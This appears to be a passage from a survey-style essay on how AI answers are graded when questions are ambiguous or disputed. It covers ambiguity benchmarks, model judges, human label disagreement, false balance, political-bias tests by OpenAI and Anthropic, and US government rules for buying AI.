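The comparison of questions is crude, though. One version scores only the words the system added or removed. If the original question is "Who made the play The Crucible?" and the reference changes "made" to "wrote", a system that changes it to "authored" gets only half the credit, even though the two rewritten questions mean the same thing.

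Finding every reading of a question is also hard. When two annotators worked on the same questions separately, their answers matched with an F1 score of only 60.8 out of 100. After other annotators checked and combined the answers, a sample scored 89.0 against the researchers' own answers.

Some questions have too many readings to list. *ASQA* (2022) introduced a task where a system writes one paragraph covering all of a question's readings. Questions had up to 46 readings, and the designers dropped 417 with more than six. A chatbot could instead ask the user which reading they meant. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions for testing this, each with a suitable follow-up question. Asking is often better for someone with one reading in mind, but it takes longer, and a short answer giving, say, two dates may be all they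 need.

When a question's answer changes over time, the answer key needs to state the date it applies to. Min and colleagues' annotators answered "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" with dates for up to three of the latest seasons before 2018, so a system that gave today's correct answer would get no credit. Lee and colleagues left out questions whose answers change, along with those that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?" This keeps their labels stable, but their test doesn't measure how well a system handles such questions.

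### Rubrics and model judges

A long answer can be worded in many correct ways, so researchers often grade answers with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, or use a model to rank them. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. It first uses GPT-4o to classify questions by whether they call for particular facts. For those that do, it extracts the main points from a reference answer and checks whether each response contains them. For open-ended requests, such as writing a CV, it uses a model to rank the responses with the help of sample answers at five levels of quality.

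The researchers compared the resulting rankings with people's, using a scale on which 100 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Method | Chinese general questions | Chinese exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shared words and phrases (ROUGE-L) | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| Model judge ranks all responses | 41.5 | 55.3 |
| MinosEval, questions sorted by GPT-4o | 45.3 | 56.1 |
| MinosEval, questions sorted by people | 47.7 | 59.8 |

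Counting shared words was almost useless. Treating the two kinds of question differently helped, but when GPT-4o sorted the questions, the gain on the exam questions was less than a point. Its sorting mistakes lowered the score by two to four points.

A rubric based on one reference answer also reflects the choices made in that answer. If the reference gives hunting as the cause of the mammoths' extinction, a response that explains the evidence about climate will miss most of the points. Fan and colleagues note that model judges can also be biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves.

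### Matching the spread of human answers

Suppose 100 people answer a question, and 60 say A and 40 say B. An answer key based on the majority records only A, leaving out the 40 B answers. A model that gives A a probability of 60% and one that gives it 99% both answer "A", so both get full marks.

A scorer can instead compare the model's probabilities with the whole spread of answers, using log loss. If the model gives A the probability *p*, its average loss in bits is

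$$-0.6 \log_2 p - 0.4 \log_2 (1-p)$$

The model that gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.97 bits, the lowest possible score. The model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 scores 2.67 bits, because it assigns almost no probability to the answer 40 people gave. Lower scores are better, so this method ranks the model that reflects the disagreement higher.

This only makes sense if the disagreement is real. If the 40 people were careless or misunderstood the instructions, it would be right to ignore their answers and use the majority's answer as the key.

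### Disagreement that careful labelling does not remove

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. This is similar to the last step of fact checking, giving a verdict.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs, using a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. Removing unreliable raters left an average of 39 ratings per pair. The researchers used some of these ratings to estimate whether the raters formed one group or several, then tested the estimate on the rest.

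Most pairs had one group of ratings, but about 20% had a substantial second group. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is always forceful. Careless answers would tend to produce a wider spread around one value rather than a second group that reappears in new ratings.

In a separate experiment, ratings varied more when people saw more context. The variance rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph. Longer texts take more effort to read, which may explain part of the increase.

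In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. They tested annotators before hiring them and kept checking their work with easy items. For two of the dataset's three sets, they chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of items in one of these sets and 32% in the other. In the third set, which they hadn't selected this way, it differed from the original single label for 11% of items.

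Sometimes the extra labels resolved the disagreement. Three of the five original annotators had decided that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that this didn't follow. In other cases, the disagreement remained. For a sentence describing a person gliding with a huge parachute, annotators split 50 to 50 on whether the person was "falling to safety".

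A small group of annotators can't reliably distinguish these cases. If 60% of people would say A and the rest would say B, most of a random group of five will say B about 32% of the time.

Surveying a large group can measure how much people disagree but may not explain why. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) traces disagreements to unclear sentences, incomplete instructions and annotator behaviour. It would make little sense to train a model to reproduce confusion caused by incomplete instructions. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) similarly argues for finding out why people disagree as well as how many do.

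Discussion might also remove some disagreements that persist when people work alone. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes annotators who disagreed because some of them had trouble imagining a different situation, and predicts that they would reach agreement if they could explain to each other what they had imagined. Neither Pavlick and Kwiatkowski nor Nie and colleagues let annotators do this, so their results show only that disagreement persists when annotators work carefully alone.

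### Training models to reflect disagreement

Training on majority labels tends to make models too confident about cases where people disagree. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, tried to correct this in two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to decide whether a text was sarcastic, positive or offensive, explain the decision and state their confidence.

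In the first of two training stages, examples counted more towards learning the label when annotators agreed, and more towards learning to explain the uncertainty when they disagreed. In the second, the model earned a larger reward the closer its confidence was to the share of annotators who agreed with its answer. If three of five annotators call a post offensive, a model that calls it offensive with 60% confidence matches them exactly, while one with 95% confidence is off by 35 percentage points.

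These are the average differences between the models' probabilities and the annotators' split:

| Task | Qwen3, majority labels | Qwen3, new method | Llama 3.1, majority labels | Llama 3.1, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.216 | 0.146 | 0.313 | 0.126 |
| Positive or negative feeling | 0.246 | 0.147 | 0.188 | 0.130 |
| Offensiveness | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.169 |

The new method did not make the models worse at predicting the majority label. But most of the improvement came from the simpler change of including explanations and confidence scores in ordinary fine-tuning.

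The target was also rough, because each text had only three to six annotators. A model that perfectly matched a three-to-two split among them might still match the wider public poorly. And the tasks involve interpretation and taste, so the results don't show that the method would make a model better at answering factual questions.

### When every answer is correct but the same

A model's answers can also vary too little when many are equally good. The models in the *One-Word Census*, for example, nearly always said "oak" when asked for a tree. Each answer is correct, so grading them one at a time won't reveal the lack of variety.

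Longer answers can be repetitive too. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

If a model gives the same valid answer every time, it matters little to someone who needs the name of one tree. It matters more when thousands of students ask for an essay topic, or when a researcher uses the model's answers to estimate what people think. To detect this repetition, a scorer has to ask the same question many times and count the different valid answers. Variety shouldn't be a goal for questions with only one correct answer, such as the capital of France, because any other answer would be wrong.

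### Popular error and false balance

The main objection to matching human answers is that it rewards popular mistakes on factual questions. Suppose again that 60 people say A and 40 say B, but B is true. A model that gives B a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 3.99 bits, the worst result so far. The model that gives A, the false answer, a probability of 0.6 still scores best. Pretraining has the same problem because it uses the same kind of loss.

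A related mistake is false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if it had two equally good sides. "Some people think vaccines cause autism, while others disagree" accurately describes what people think, but a reader could easily conclude that the evidence is evenly divided.

One reply is that human answers should serve as ground truth only for some questions. Whether fluoride causes cancer doesn't depend on what people believe, but what a sentence implies depends largely on how people understand it. If careful readers split 50 to 50 on what "falling to safety" implies, there may be nothing further to discover.

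A model can also report opinion and evidence separately. For example, it can say, "Most people in the survey said A, but the evidence supports B." This includes the 40 people's opinions without treating a vote as proof. A scorer would then check two factual claims, one about the survey and one about the world.

When a question divides experts, the spread of informed opinion is a better guide than the spread of public opinion. Someone still has to choose the experts, and choosing too narrowly hides a real dispute, while choosing too broadly creates a false one. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Even so, for a question about mammoths, asking people who have studied their remains is much more likely to produce a useful range of answers than counting web pages.

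These replies meet the objection fairly well, but they all require the scorer to know which kind of question it is dealing with.

### Deciding which kind of question it is

Models have trouble even with ambiguity, which is probably one of the easier cases. Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, whether factual questions were ambiguous. Its F1 score for finding the ambiguous ones was 3.7 out of 100 with a simple prompt and 45.3 with instructions that explained ambiguity. A method that counted how many different answers a model gave did no better than calling every question ambiguous.

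Lee and colleagues' system generates several possible answers and checks each pair for contradictions. It scored 61.3 on ambiguous questions and 85.7 on the others. It must identify which answers conflict, so gaps in a model's knowledge can cause mistakes. A model that lacks information about the US state of Georgia will not detect the ambiguity in the question about Georgia's capital.

Their system isn't designed to recognise expert disputes or questions of value, which are harder to separate. "Should our city add fluoride to its water?" involves factual questions about cancer, how much fluoride helps teeth and what it costs, as well as a question of value about whether a city should treat everyone's water. A good answer would be firm about the cancer claim, give a range where estimates differ, and describe the main views about public health and individual choice. A single score for "balance"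 can't reward all three.

People on different sides of a dispute may also disagree about whether the question is settled or open. By classifying the question either way, a scorer can favour one side before grading any answers. Political questions often have this problem.

### Tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to emotionally charged. OpenAI used a model to check the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

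OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how it answers political questions.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* describes an Anthropic test that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair made similar requests from opposite political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, and also checked for refusals and whether each answer acknowledged opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

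Anthropic's method of comparing responses to paired prompts works well for questions of value. If a model writes a thoughtful essay for one side of the abortion debate and three weak sentences for the other, the comparison shows the unequal treatment. But equal treatment is the wrong standard when one prompt in a pair relies on a false claim, because a model that corrects the claim will seem less helpful to that side. Anthropic says it wants Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so someone has to decide where consensus exists before the score means much.

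Both companies also tested their own products and used their own models as judges. A judge may fail to detect political assumptions that it shares with the model being tested.

In a 2025 study conducted outside the companies, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the political slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. For 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant. The study came out before the two company tests and used older models, so it doesn't directly contradict their scores, but it shows why a company's own score may not convince users.

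An accurate answer about a disputed fact may still seem biased to many people if it helps one party's case. A developer who trained a model to avoid such ratings could repeat the popular-error problem by making the model less accurate.

### US rules for government purchases

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for the language models the US government buys. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

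A model can therefore write a one-sided speech on request. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's example of an "ideological dogma", DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Whether DEI is a dogma is a political question on which Americans disagree.

In a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies must put both principles into new contracts for language models and give their staff a way to report violations. They may end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

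Vought set no pass mark and gave no list of settled questions. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, such as the model's usage policy and a summary of its training and test results. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and Vought's example is a test with pairs of political prompts, the method Anthropic used. Agencies may also request the model's instructions for handling information that is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". That last category covers expert disputes and questions of taste, but the developer still decides which questions belong in it.

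Individual agencies have since issued their own instructions. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the memo to its purchases in May. On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its purchasing staff contract templates for both principles, and Harper reports that compliance is mandatory. Vought's memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible.

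The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, chose softer wording. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to its draft contract clause, and the complaints included the draft's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that term and removes the ban on partisan or ideological judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

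Vought's memo remains in force, so the neutrality requirement still applies to agencies despite the GSA's change. The GSA clause also keeps some of it indirectly, by letting the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Sellers must report within seven days any major change that makes a model substantially more biased or less truthful.

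These tests will need an answer key. The government can check answers about dates or budget figures against records, but for a politically disputed question, its testers will first have to decide whether the evidence has settled it. The clause also lets the government choose what else to test for. A seller could therefore lose a contract for describing two sides of a question the government considers settled, or for giving a firm answer to one it considers open.
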